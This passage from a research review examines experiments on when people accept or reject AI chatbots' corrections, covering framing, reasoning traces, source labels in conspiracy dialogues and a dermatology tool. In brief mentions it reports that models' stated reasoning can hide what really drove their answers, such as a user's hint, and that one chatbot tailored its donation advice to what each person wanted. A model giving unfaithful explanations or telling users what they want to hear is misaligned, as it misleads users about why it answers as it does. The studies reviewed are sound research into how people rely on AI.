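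About half of the participants talked to a chatbot based on GPT-3, an early large language model, and the rest talked to a version of ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that follows fixed rules. The paper's supplementary data show how trustworthy each group thought the chatbot was.

| Average rating of trustworthiness (1 to 7) | Told it was caring | Told it had no motives | Told it was manipulative |
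|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 5.13 | 4.59 | 3.81 |
| ELIZA | 1.83 | 1.88 | 2.02 |

A one-sentence description changed how much people trusted a chatbot that could hold a plausible conversation. It didn't have this effect with ELIZA, which most users complained was repetitive and made no sense. Messages about a model may therefore matter most when a person's own experience of it is ambiguous.

The evidence that the descriptions changed behaviour is weaker. Conversations were about equally long in all three groups. Zewe reports that people who believed the chatbot was caring talked to it more positively, which made its replies more positive. But the supplementary data show no significant upward trend in what those participants wrote. The only clear trend was among GPT-3 users who concluded that the chatbot was manipulative, whose messages became more negative as the conversation went on. The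 researchers grouped people by their own conclusions for this analysis, so an unpleasant conversation may have caused their suspicion rather than resulted from it. The survey also had no question about whether participants had followed the chatbot's advice.

A more recent experiment did find a clear change in behaviour. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) asked 149 people in India and the United States to write short texts on topics such as a favourite food, with an AI suggesting words as they typed. Some participants first saw a chart of the AI's supposed values, which the researchers made from GPT-4o's answers to 15 survey questions about subjects such as religion and trust. Seeing the chart reduced the share of the finished text that came from the AI by 20% on average.

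Most of the AI's suggestions were neutral on the values in the chart, so participants were probably not just rejecting suggestions they disagreed with. The chart may have reminded them that the text came from something with a point of view and given them a reason to use their own words. But suggestions about a favourite food are neither right nor wrong, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would become better at judging when to accept a correction or simply accept fewer corrections.

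### AI literacy and the appeal of magic

A short video or chart adds only a little to what people already know about AI. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, found that people who knew less about AI were generally more willing to use it. In one study, 1,006 US adults answered 25 questions about AI, then rated whether they would prefer a person or an AI to do five tasks, such as coming up with a funny story or recommending what to do on a date. People who got ten more answers right favoured the human by about one point more on a seven-point scale.

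The researchers attribute this to people seeing AI as magic. People who scored lower were more likely to agree with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry", and people who agreed were more willing to use AI. But the researchers estimate that seeing AI as magic explains only about 10% to 30% of the link between knowledge and willingness in that study.

Another study, of 1,000 people, also found that those with lower scores were more receptive to AI, although the relationship was weak. They also rated AI as less capable of tasks such as composing a song or driving a car, and were more afraid of its effects on humanity. This is evidence against the idea that people turn to AI only because they expect it to do well. Some of them apparently like the idea of a machine doing something that seems to require a human, even if they doubt the machine will do it well.

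This may not hold for factual disagreements. Tully and colleagues found that the relationship reversed for tasks people associate with abilities that humans and machines share, such as logic and calculation. For those tasks, people who knew more about AI were more willing to use it. Checking a fact is probably closer to these tasks than to writing a funny story. The researchers also measured preferences and reported use, and someone happy to let an AI plan a date might still ignore it when it contradicts them.

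Tully and colleagues warn that efforts to demystify AI may make it less appealing. The machine video provides a small test of this, because it explained how language models work to people who knew little about them. These viewers felt more positive about language models than people who had watched nothing, and in the second study they agreed with Theta about as often as that group did. But the video lasted less than five minutes and the questions were factual, so the warning could still be right about creative and personal tasks, where the appeal of magic seems strongest.

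## Showing the model's reasoning to the user

Anyone who uses a recent chatbot may see it display its working before it answers. This is probably the strongest everyday cue for the reasoner view, because it looks like somebody thinking a problem through. The working could also persuade people who have no view of what the model is, because it contains good arguments. Recent experiments suggest that people agree with a model more when they can see its reasons, but few of the experiments show why.

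### Reasoning traces and their faithfulness

A reasoning trace is the text a model produces before its final answer. Models solve hard problems more often when they write this text first, so developers now train some models to do it at length. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reproduces a trace in which DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, solves a calculus problem. Partway through, the model writes "But wait: Is that property always valid?" and then derives the same rule a second time.

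A model's reasoning trace affects its answer, because each token depends on the ones before it, but the trace need not describe the calculations inside the network that produce each token. It may therefore not be the report of thoughts that we would take it for if a person had written it. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) cites research from 2023 in which models' stated reasoning did not match the factors that determined their answers. For example, a model might favour an answer because the user hinted at it, then produce a derivation that never mentions the hint. Palod and colleagues add that a model can reach a right answer through a trace that is wrong or makes no sense, so a convincing trace is weak evidence that the answer is right.

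Many users never see the trace itself. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what seems to be a summary of it, according to Palod and colleagues. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), participants found R1's raw traces harder to interpret, and more mentally demanding, than summaries or explanations of them. Chatbots also commonly explain their answers, but the explanation may have little to do with how the model reached the answer.

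Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, observed 16 people using ChatGPT to answer questions. Nine of them believed its explanations showed more or less faithfully how it had reached its answers, in some cases because the explanations came in steps. Three others strongly disagreed, one of whom said ChatGPT was "trained to provide answers that look like an explanation". These interviews are good evidence that users hold different beliefs about the same text, but the sample is too small to show whether those beliefs affected how often people heeded ChatGPT.

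### Accepting right and wrong answers

Palod and colleagues tested whether reasons help people judge answers they can't check themselves. They gave 125 high school graduates eight maths, physics and chemistry problems each from an Indian engineering entrance exam, mostly too hard for them to solve. Participants saw R1's answer to each problem, which was wrong half the time, and earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether it was right. The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five displays.

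| Shown with the problem | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Answer and reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Answer and summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

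The trace raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points and left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged. This result is more favorable than the paper's abstract, which suggests that traces make people accept answers whether or not they are right. People also did worst with no explanation on the paper's measure of "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong (47.3%, compared with 41.9% with the trace). Only the one-sided argument raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Arguments on both sides raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones.

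None of this is strong evidence, because each acceptance rate in the table is based on about 100 judgments. Gaps of up to about 14 points could be due to chance, and the only larger difference from the answer-only group is the trace's effect on right answers. Most participants also didn't give their own answer first, so we can't calculate a switch rate or RAIR.

Kim and colleagues ran a larger experiment, in which 308 people answered eight factual questions with help from Theta, a fictional model later used in the video experiment. The researchers varied whether Theta was right and whether it explained its answer. An explanation raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 78.2%, and with wrong answers from 78.2% to 82.8%. With or without an explanation, people agreed more with the wrong answers because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Links to sources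 were more useful. When Theta gave no explanation, they raised agreement with right answers to 73.4% and lowered agreement with wrong ones to 68.2%.

Kim and colleagues got these explanations by asking ChatGPT to explain why a particular answer was correct, whether or not it was, so the explanations were not reasoning traces. Palod and colleagues produced their one-sided arguments in much the same way. In the two experiments, such text raised acceptance of right answers by 11 to 14 points and of wrong answers by 4 or 5. Explanations therefore seem to reduce under-reliance more than they increase over-reliance, at least when the model is wrong half the time.

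### The errors people notice

Three of the 12 explanations that Theta gave for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta wrote that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it gave, about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, put the share at roughly half. People agreed with the wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it didn't.

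A reader can spot this contradiction by comparing two statements on the screen, but would have to know the populations or look them up to spot a false answer that was consistent. Kim and colleagues expected most people to notice the contradictions because the explanations were short and needed no special knowledge, and they warn that people may miss one in a long or technical text. A contradiction means only that at least one statement is false, and the answer may still be correct. The researchers didn't plant these contradictions, so people may have doubted those three answers for other reasons. But agreement dropped similarly in the video experiment, in which researchers did plant contradictions, and the drop was larger among people who had watched the machine video.

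*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested which errors people notice in a model's reasoning about moral questions. Each of 800 participants saw a picture, a short description of a situation, and a model's reasoning and verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers removed a necessary step, added a contradiction or inserted a detail that was not in the picture or the description. They treated the labels in an existing set of moral judgments as correct, and made half of the verdicts disagree with them.

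| Reasoning shown | Reported an error: right verdict | Reported an error: wrong verdict | Agreement with right verdict (1 to 7) | Agreement with wrong verdict (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4% | 27% | 5.86 | 2.54 |
| Missing step | 31% | 48% | 5.15 | 2.81 |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% | 4.62 | 2.45 |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% | 4.68 | 2.07 |

Overall, people noticed 69% of contradictions and 66% of invented details, but only 39% of missing steps. This fits the explanation for Kim and colleagues' result. Participants could spot a contradiction by comparing two sentences and an invented detail by checking the picture, but a missing step left nothing on the screen to compare.

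People were much more likely to report an error in the reasoning when the verdict was wrong, and 27% did so even when the reasoning was sound. Most people disagreed with the wrong verdicts, so they may have read the reasoning more critically because they disliked its conclusion, or reported an error to express their disagreement. Either would be a problem when a model is right and the user is wrong, because the user would be most likely to find fault with its reasoning then.

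Park and colleagues found that flawed reasoning lowered agreement with correct verdicts by 0.7 to 1.2 points. It had a smaller and less consistent effect on agreement with wrong verdicts, which people mostly rejected anyway. When the researchers varied the tone, people reported errors in 40.5% of cases if the reasoning used words such as "definitely" and "clear", compared with 47.0% if it was neutral, but they agreed with the verdict about equally with either tone. Every participant saw some reasoning, so we can't tell from the experiment whether displaying it raised acceptance of correct verdicts, wrong verdicts or both.

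### Ways of laying out the reasoning

Lim and colleagues compared six ways of laying out a model's reasoning, including plain steps, a plan that is then carried out, and a series of smaller problems. Fifty people looked for errors in examples of reasoning about arithmetic, facts and logic. The researchers had inserted one error into some of the examples, and the rest were correct.

Plain steps worked best for helping people spot errors. People found the faulty step in 95.5% of the flawed examples and reported an error in 7.7% of the sound ones. With a plan, the most popular layout, they found 57.1% of the faulty steps and reported errors in 19.2% of the sound examples. Splitting the problem into smaller ones helped people find errors (90.5%) but produced the most false alarms (20.8%). Each person judged each layout only once in this task, so the gap in false alarms between plain steps and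 a plan may reflect the answers of about three people.

False alarms could lead to under-reliance, since someone who mistakenly sees an error in sound reasoning has a reason to reject a right answer. But Lim and colleagues chose only problems that the model had answered correctly in all six layouts, and they asked people how much they would rely on the reasoning instead of observing whether they did. The study therefore measures how well people check reasoning, not whether any layout made them more likely to accept right or wrong answers.

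### Good advice for the wrong reasons

On personal questions, people may care whether they share a model's reasons as well as whether those reasons are sound. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, asked 121 people about eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a friend's birthday party or stay home to prepare for work. They used a questionnaire to find which of two competing values each person ranked higher. They treated the option that fitted the higher-ranked value as the one the person's values favoured, and built three AI advisors around that option.

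Suppose a participant valued caring for others more than achievement. One advisor told them to go to the party because it would show the friend that they cared. A second also recommended going, but because it would strengthen their reputation, a reason the participant would probably reject. A third appealed to care but recommended staying at home, because looking after a friendship also means not exhausting yourself. When asked whom they would consult, participants chose the advisor that shared their values but gave different advice 40% of the time, the one that matched them on both 31% of the time, and the one that agreed with their choice for a different reason 29% of the time.

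People may therefore welcome disagreement from a model that appeals to what they care about. But the researchers didn't show anyone an advisor that differed from them on both the recommendation and the reasons, so the 40% could reflect an interest in hearing the other side, whatever reasons the advisor gave. The researchers also didn't use the questionnaire to predict what people would decide, so the "opposite" recommendation may sometimes have been the one a participant wanted.

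The preference did not carry over to new tasks, where no advisor had a clear lead. People declined all three advisors in 12% of cases when the AI would only give advice, but in 38% when it would act for them. All of these results are about choosing advisors, so they don't show whether anyone would have changed a decision.

### Responding to reasons or to a reasoner

People in these experiments may heed a model more when it shows its reasoning because they think it reasons. Palod and colleagues speculate that users see familiar problem-solving language and infer that the answer must be right. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) likewise links visible reasoning to anthropomorphism, to a belief that the model knows better, and to deference. Testing this explanation would require measuring both the belief and the decision, but most researchers have only changed the display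 and have not measured the belief.

*Watching AI Think* (2026) comes closer to measuring beliefs. Participants discussed personal problems with a chatbot that showed no thinking, emotionally supportive thinking or thinking that stressed expertise. What the chatbot showed affected how empathetic and trustworthy it seemed. Seeing a chatbot as empathetic is close to attributing experience to it, but the experiment didn't test whether participants would give up an answer the chatbot disagreed with.

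Palod and colleagues asked participants whether each display had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. Participants said yes for 83% of the one-sided arguments but only 56.5% of the reasoning traces, even though a different model had written the arguments after R1 had answered. A tidy argument apparently gives people a stronger impression of seeing how a model thinks than the model's own trace does. Participants accepted 87% of the answers when they found the trace helpful and 36% when they didn't. The impression of reasoning may have persuaded them, but they gave these ratings after judging the answer, so they may have called a trace helpful because they had already accepted its conclusion.

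The best evidence comes from *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025), in which 752 people decided whether to hire job candidates, saw an AI's recommendation and then decided again. One group saw a brief version of the AI's reasoning, another saw a longer version, and a third saw only a message that the AI was thinking. The researchers included that message so that all three groups would understand that the AI could reason.

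In the second half of the task, participants also knew how well each candidate's personality fitted the job, and the researchers told them that the AI lacked this information. The researchers had designed the task so that this information would make people more accurate than the AI. Even so, participants' final decisions matched the AI's recommendation more often when they saw its reasoning (81.3% with the brief version, 81.7% with the longer one and 77.3% without it).

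The extra information improved accuracy by 18.2% without the reasoning, 16.2% with the brief version and 15.0% with the longer one, so the reasoning seems to have led people to neglect what they knew. Part of this difference may be because people who saw the reasoning were already slightly more accurate in the first half. Chen, Gao and Liang don't report agreement separately for right and wrong recommendations, so we can't tell how much of the increase was over-reliance.

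If the message convinced everyone that the AI could reason, the rise of about 4 points must have come from something else, such as the arguments themselves. But the longer version, which gave three lines of reasoning for the same recommendation, persuaded people no more than the brief version, which gave one. Perhaps one argument was enough, or perhaps people responded to the presence of reasoning without weighing it. The researchers also didn't ask whether participants thought the AI reasoned, and seeing a paragraph of its reasoning may do more than a message to convince people that it does.

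A better experiment would vary the reasons and people's beliefs about the model separately. Half the participants would read that the model works problems out, and half that it only reproduces patterns in text. The researchers would then ask everyone whether they thought the model could reason. After that, participants would answer each question, see the model disagree and decide whether to switch. Each half would be split in the same way into three groups. One would see only the model's answer, one would see the answer with real reasons, and one would see the answer with empty working of the same length, which would include phrases such as "let me check that" but no facts or arguments.

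People might expect a model that reasons to be more accurate, so the researchers should also give all participants the same information about its past accuracy on similar questions. If people respond to the impression that the model reasons, those who read that it works problems out should change their answers more often even when they see only its answer, and empty working should persuade people nearly as well as real reasons. If they respond to the content, real reasons should persuade them more than empty working, whichever description they read.

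The model would need to be right in about half of the disagreements so that researchers could calculate both RAIR and RSR. Believing that a model reasons doesn't help people tell its right answers from its wrong ones, so that belief alone should raise RAIR and lower RSR. Good reasons could raise RAIR with less damage to RSR, because an argument for a wrong answer is more likely to contain a flaw that people can spot. The experiment would also need roughly 2,400 independent disagreements in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a 4-point difference between switch rates of around 60%.

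## The same objection from a machine or a person: conspiracy dialogues and source labels

Researchers can also separate the effects of a model's arguments from those of people's beliefs about the model by keeping the arguments the same and changing who people think is making them. If people heed a chatbot because they see it as impartial or knowledgeable, they should respond differently when they think the same words come from a person. Researchers have tested this with conspiracy theories, which people hold much more firmly than a guess about Colombia's population. One experiment found no difference between AI and human labels, but a later experiment found that people changed their minds less when they thought they were talking to an AI.

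### Arguing with conspiracy believers

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. A language model summarized each answer in one sentence, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory over three rounds of conversation, responding to the evidence each person had given. A control group discussed an unrelated topic. Afterward, everyone rated the sentence again.

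The conversations reduced belief by about 20% on average, which would take someone from 80% confident to 64%. The first of the two experiments included follow-ups, and the effect was still there after two months. Belief fell even among people with entrenched views, and participants became less confident in conspiracy theories they hadn't discussed.

The finding held after the researchers corrected errors in their data. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* explains that they had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. They published corrected data in September 2026, with 2,044 people in the main analyses, and still estimated the reduction at about 20%. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan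 Nyhan and his students reproduced the result in two independent experiments.

If we take expert consensus as the standard, the chatbot was right in these conversations, so participants who kept their mistaken beliefs were under-relying on it. The chatbot didn't argue against true beliefs, so the experiments can't show whether people would have given those up as easily.

To find out why the conversations worked, the same researchers tested eight versions on 1,297 people in *Just the facts*. The effect survived most of the changes, but according to *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026), it disappeared when the chatbot tried to persuade people without presenting counterevidence. The facts were therefore necessary, but people might have accepted them only because they thought a machine had no agenda. Nieman Lab quotes a claim that this "still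 works even for people who strongly distrust AI", which counts against that explanation, although the method could still work less well for them.

### An AI or an expert

In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) tested the explanation directly. They had GPT-4o argue with 955 people for two rounds, and randomly told each person that they were talking to either an AI or an "expert". They also varied whether the chatbot wrote in a more human-like style. Of the participants, 506 discussed a conspiracy theory and 449 another belief that most experts reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim.

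Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 points for the other beliefs. Neither the label nor the writing style made a detectable difference. Boissin and colleagues report that the data were about 518,000 times more likely if neither had any effect. This figure is less decisive than it sounds because it comes from removing six terms from the analysis at once (the label, the style, and their combinations with each other and with the type of belief). Evidence of only 9 to 1 against each term would multiply to roughly the same number.

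The margin of error was about 2.4 points for the comparison between the two types of belief, and was probably similar for the label. The experiment could therefore have missed a label effect of a point or two, but probably not one of 5 points.

Some participants didn't believe the label. Of those who expected an expert, 45% later described their partner in terms that showed they thought it was human, and 21% suspected an AI. The rest wrote too little to tell. Leaving out those who suspected an AI didn't change the result. More people dropped out of the expert group (47.5%, against 42.7% of the AI group), but the result held when the researchers assumed that nobody who left had changed their mind.

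This null result implies that the chatbot's success didn't depend on people knowing it was a machine. A person who could produce the same facts as quickly and calmly should have persuaded them about as well. But beliefs about the source could still matter. If people trust AIs and experts about equally on these topics, swapping the labels would change nothing, even if trust matters a lot. The "expert" label also implied both a human and a specialist, and people might have liked one and resented the other, so the two reactions could have cancelled out. Boissin and colleagues also didn't vary what people thought an AI was, so we can't tell whether people who saw AIs as pattern-matchers were harder to persuade.

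Labels have also had little effect on political persuasion. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a conversation with a chatbot raised support for a policy by 13.1 points out of 100 with a label identifying it as an AI and by 12.6 points without one. Nearly everyone in the labelled group (97.8%) remembered the label, and the researchers could rule out a label effect larger than 3.7 points. However, many people in the unlabelled group may have realised they were talking to an AI anyway. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found the same for written policy messages.

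### A human label that worked better

Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, expected an AI label to help because people might feel less judged by a machine and see it as more neutral. They recruited people with negative views of the COVID-19 vaccine and had Claude Sonnet 4 argue with each of them for three rounds about a pandemic conspiracy theory that person believed. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI, and others that it was a communication student, a journalist or a social worker in training. To make the human label believable, they added typing delays and occasional spelling mistakes, and ran the experiment only during office hours.

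Confidence in the theory fell by 7 points with the AI label and about 13 points with the human label. It rose by less than 1 point in a control group that talked about the fire service. The chatbot used the same instructions under both labels, so the difference is evidence that people can rely too little on an objection when they believe it comes from a machine.

The gap between the two groups may be smaller than it looks. Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, leaving about 180 in the human-label group. Those who remained may have been easier to persuade in general. If the 87 hadn't changed their minds at all, including them would have reduced the group's average drop to just under 9 points, close to the 7 points in the AI group.

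The share of people who stopped believing the theory also differed less clearly between the two labels. With the AI label, 12% ended below the midpoint of the confidence scale, compared with 18% with the human label, a difference that could be due to chance. These percentages are roughly comparable to a RAIR of 0.12 and 0.18. Average confidence can therefore fall while most people still hold the belief.

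Participants rated the supposed human as more neutral than the AI, and those who saw their partner as more neutral changed their minds more. But they gave these ratings after the conversation, so being persuaded may have made the partner seem more neutral. Ballot and colleagues suggest two reasons why they found a label effect and Boissin and colleagues didn't: health is more personal than most conspiracy theories, and people have become warier of AI. They didn't test either explanation.

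### Lower ratings for the same advice

Labels also affect how people rate advice. In one experiment in *Me vs. the machine?* (Osborne and Bailey, 2025), 527 people read the same four sentences of dating advice. ChatGPT wrote the advice, but the researchers told half the participants that another online worker had written it.

| Average rating (1 to 7) | Attributed to ChatGPT | Attributed to an online worker |
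|---|---|---|
| Effective | 5.30 | 5.85 |
| High quality | 5.41 | 5.74 |
| Authentic | 5.02 | 5.78 |
| Would recommend it to others | 5.32 | 5.72 |

In an earlier experiment, participants who didn't know the source of any of the advice rated this text higher in quality than advice written by people (6.02 compared with 4.98). The ChatGPT label therefore lowered ratings of advice that people liked when they judged it blind. Osborne and Bailey call the last measure in the table "advice uptake", but nobody had to act on the advice. They acknowledge that people might follow good advice grudgingly while giving it a lower rating.

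In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) ran an experiment in which they showed 1,502 US adults conversations where a fictional patient asked for medical advice. Depending on the participant's group, the advice came from a human nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses and analysis plan.

People rated the human nurse's advice as more credible (3.53 out of 5) than the AI nurse's (3.13) or ChatGPT's (3.21). They also agreed slightly more that the patient should follow it (3.36 out of 4, compared with 3.20 and 3.22). Describing the AI as a medical specialist made no significant difference overall, but people who were more sceptical of doctors rated the AI nurse as slightly more competent (a correlation of .18).

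Landrum and colleagues also varied whether the advice, all of it accurate, matched common sense. In one counterintuitive example, participants read that a patient with chest discomfort probably had acid reflux and didn't need emergency care. Counterintuitive advice scored 3.12 for credibility and intuitive advice scored 3.46, and the gap was larger for chest discomfort than for a question about diet.

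People were reluctant to accept correct advice that conflicted with their expectations, and about equally so whether it came from a nurse or an AI. Conflict with common sense had a larger effect than the source on whether people thought the patient should follow the advice (0.28 points, compared with about 0.15). People were judging what a stranger should do, though, and someone with chest pain might decide differently.

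In the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, people instead rated the chatbot as more rational, convincing and trustworthy than human advisors, but donations didn't differ significantly, even when the researchers accounted for how much each person had planned to give. A source's ratings, high or low, may therefore be a poor guide to people's decisions.

We can learn less about disagreement from the experiment, because neither kind of advisor disagreed much. In 3% of conversations, human advisors openly challenged what the participant was doing, and the chatbot never did. When Maier and colleagues asked the model directly how to split the lottery prize, it allocated everything to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation it suggested much smaller donations, apparently adapting to what each person wanted.

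The more people thought their advisor agreed with them, the less manipulative they found it, with a correlation of about −.4 for both the chatbot and the human advisors. People may therefore be most suspicious of a model's motives when it contradicts them, even if it is right. But the correlation has other possible explanations, such as that people who liked their advisor rated it well on both questions.

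### Judging an argument or its source

The source should matter less when people can judge more of the message for themselves. If ChatGPT says only that Germany has more people than Colombia, the reader can judge the claim only by how reliable ChatGPT is. If it presents an argument, the reader can also consider whether the argument makes sense and answers their own evidence. An argument's soundness doesn't depend on who makes it, so a source label should affect responses to a bare verdict more than responses to a long argument.

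Several results fit this account. Boissin and colleagues' chatbot made detailed arguments and Landes and colleagues' moral advice gave reasons, and in both studies the label had no detectable effect. When Colombatto and Fleming showed people only an advisor's choice, participants switched more often for an algorithm than for a person. The dating advice told people to know their values and be honest with themselves but offered no evidence, and its label did affect ratings.

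Other results don't fit this account. Ballot and colleagues' chatbot also argued at length, yet the human label worked better. In Jones and colleagues' conversations, people who had learned that an assistant was always wrong were much harder to persuade, even though it still gave arguments. The account therefore has to allow that people can rarely check a whole argument. A reply to a conspiracy theory about vaccines might cite trial results that the reader can't look up during the conversation, or leave out evidence on the other side. The reader has to trust that the results are accurate and that nothing important is missing, and has less reason to do so if they think the source wants to mislead them.

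In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested the effect of such suspicion. They had ChatGPT argue with 2,144 Americans for three rounds about a claim most academic economists reject, such as the claim that tax cuts pay for themselves. Beforehand, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources aligned with the party they opposed. The strongest version of this warning included a photograph of OpenAI's Sam Altman with a politician from that party.

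Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken claim fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, which means ChatGPT had 28% less influence. Among people who had agreed strongly with the claim, 34.4% fully reversed their view without a warning, compared with 22.1% with the strongest one. People who saw that warning wrote more and argued back more, so it didn't make them lose interest in the conversation.

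This experiment is one of the few that changed a belief about a model and then measured whether people heeded it. The belief concerned the model's political loyalties, not its ability to reason. ChatGPT kept most of its influence even after the strongest warning, so people seem to have weighed both the argument and the source. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found that disclosing a chatbot's intention to persuade reduced its influence, but disclosing that it was an AI did not. People's beliefs about a source's aims may matter more than whether they think it is a machine.

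The account is also difficult to test because a label can have an effect only if it changes how much people trust the source. When a label has no effect, people may have judged the argument on its content, or they may have trusted both sources equally. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to present the same objection under each label, both as a bare verdict and as a full argument, and measure how much people trusted each source.

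### Judging new claims without the chatbot

Someone who accepts a chatbot's correction doesn't necessarily get better at spotting the next false claim. Costello and colleagues' participants became less confident in conspiracy theories they hadn't discussed, but people who became more sceptical of everything would show the same change. Researchers have to test people on both true and false claims to find out whether they learn to tell them apart.

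Over a month, Rani and colleagues had 67 people judge whether news headlines and their accompanying pictures were real or fake. Participants discussed some of the items with a chatbot built on GPT-4o, which argued with them when they were wrong and reinforced their answer when they were right. The researchers had removed in advance the items that the chatbot misclassified, so people generally had good reason to listen to it. Participants then judged new items without help.

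Talking to the chatbot improved people's accuracy by an average of 21% on the items they discussed. But their accuracy on the new items that followed was 15.3% lower in week 4 than at the start, mainly because they became worse at recognising fakes. Rani and colleagues conclude that the chatbot may weaken people's ability to detect misinformation.

The evidence that the chatbot failed to teach participants is stronger than the evidence that it harmed them. In each session, participants judged items without help before talking to the chatbot, and their accuracy on these didn't change significantly over the month. If they had lost the skill, their accuracy should have fallen there too. It declined only on the items they judged after a conversation, when they may have been tired or used to the chatbot doing the checking. Everyone in the study used the chatbot, so there was no comparison group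 to show whether people would have done worse by the fourth week without it.

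## Dermatologists shown an AI answer that contradicts their own

Physicians who disagree with an AI about a diagnosis know the subject and can often tell whether evidence supports a conclusion. Most participants in the experiments on quizzes and hiring had neither advantage. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested whether physicians use this knowledge to decide when to accept an AI's answer over their own. The AI's answers made the physicians more accurate, but they would have been even more accurate if they had accepted every answer. Whether they changed their minds depended heavily on whether they thought the AI's sources supported its answer.

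### The CORA experiment

CORA searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook for relevant passages and gives them to a language model, which answers the question and cites the passages it used. In this experiment, the model was Llama 4 Scout, which hospitals can run on their own computers.

The participants were 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Twenty had at least ten years of experience after residency. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. For each question, they first chose an answer alone, then saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited. They rated whether each passage contained enough information to support CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own. The researchers hid the names of the guidelines and the textbook so that physicians would judge the text and not the source's reputation, and they did not tell the physicians which answers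 were right.

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved, 8 stayed the same and 1 got worse. No group reconsidered its answers without CORA, so some of this gain may have come from reconsidering alone.

Physicians accepted 64.3% of CORA's good corrections (RAIR) and kept 64.6% of their own right answers when CORA was wrong (RSR). People in the population quiz accepted a similar share of good corrections but kept only about 43% of their right answers. The physicians were therefore better at telling when to accept CORA's answer, although their RSR comes from only 48 decisions and could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 78%.

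### The cost of rejecting right answers

This table shows how often CORA was right and what happened in each kind of case. The figures are calculated from the counts that Chanda and colleagues report.

| Before the physician saw CORA's answer | Decisions | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 473 | 467 |
| Only CORA right | 171 | 110 |
| Only the physician right | 48 | 31 |
| Both wrong | 44 | 0 |
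| Total | 736 | 608 |

Putting these shares into the formula for final accuracy gives:

0.643 + (0.232 × 0.643) + (0.065 × 0.646) ≈ 0.834

The true figure was slightly lower, at 82.6%, because physicians dropped six right answers that CORA had just confirmed.

CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, so physicians who always followed it would have scored 87.5%. Its accuracy also works out at 87.5% in the paper's separate figures for 192 questions, where three physicians rated the citations for each question. In 692 decisions, at least one of CORA's answer and the physician's initial answer was right, so a physician who always picked the right one would have scored 94.0%.

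Physicians missed more right answers by relying on CORA too little than by relying on it too much, though the danger named in the paper's title is "false reliance". They failed to adopt 61 right answers from CORA and gave up 17 of their own right answers for its wrong ones. This was mainly because CORA was right in most of the disagreements.

### Citations that seem to support an answer

Physicians responded very differently to CORA depending on whether they judged that at least one of the cited passages supported its answer.

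| Response to CORA | Saw a supporting citation | Saw no supporting citation |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted CORA's right answer after starting with a wrong one (RAIR) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Kept their own right answer when CORA was wrong (RSR) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians had good reason to pay attention to the citations. When a majority of the physicians who rated a question saw support for CORA's answer, the answer was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% otherwise. But a passage can describe the right disease or drug without establishing the answer, and Chanda and colleagues think physicians could not reliably tell the difference. A citation that only seems to support a wrong answer may be more dangerous than no citation, because it makes the answer look checked.

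Physicians also seem to have given too much weight to the lack of a supporting citation. There were 75 disagreements in which they saw no such citation and either they or CORA had the right answer. CORA was right in 50 of them. Physicians rejected nearly all of CORA's errors but ended with only 40 right answers, so they would have done better by switching to CORA's answer every time.

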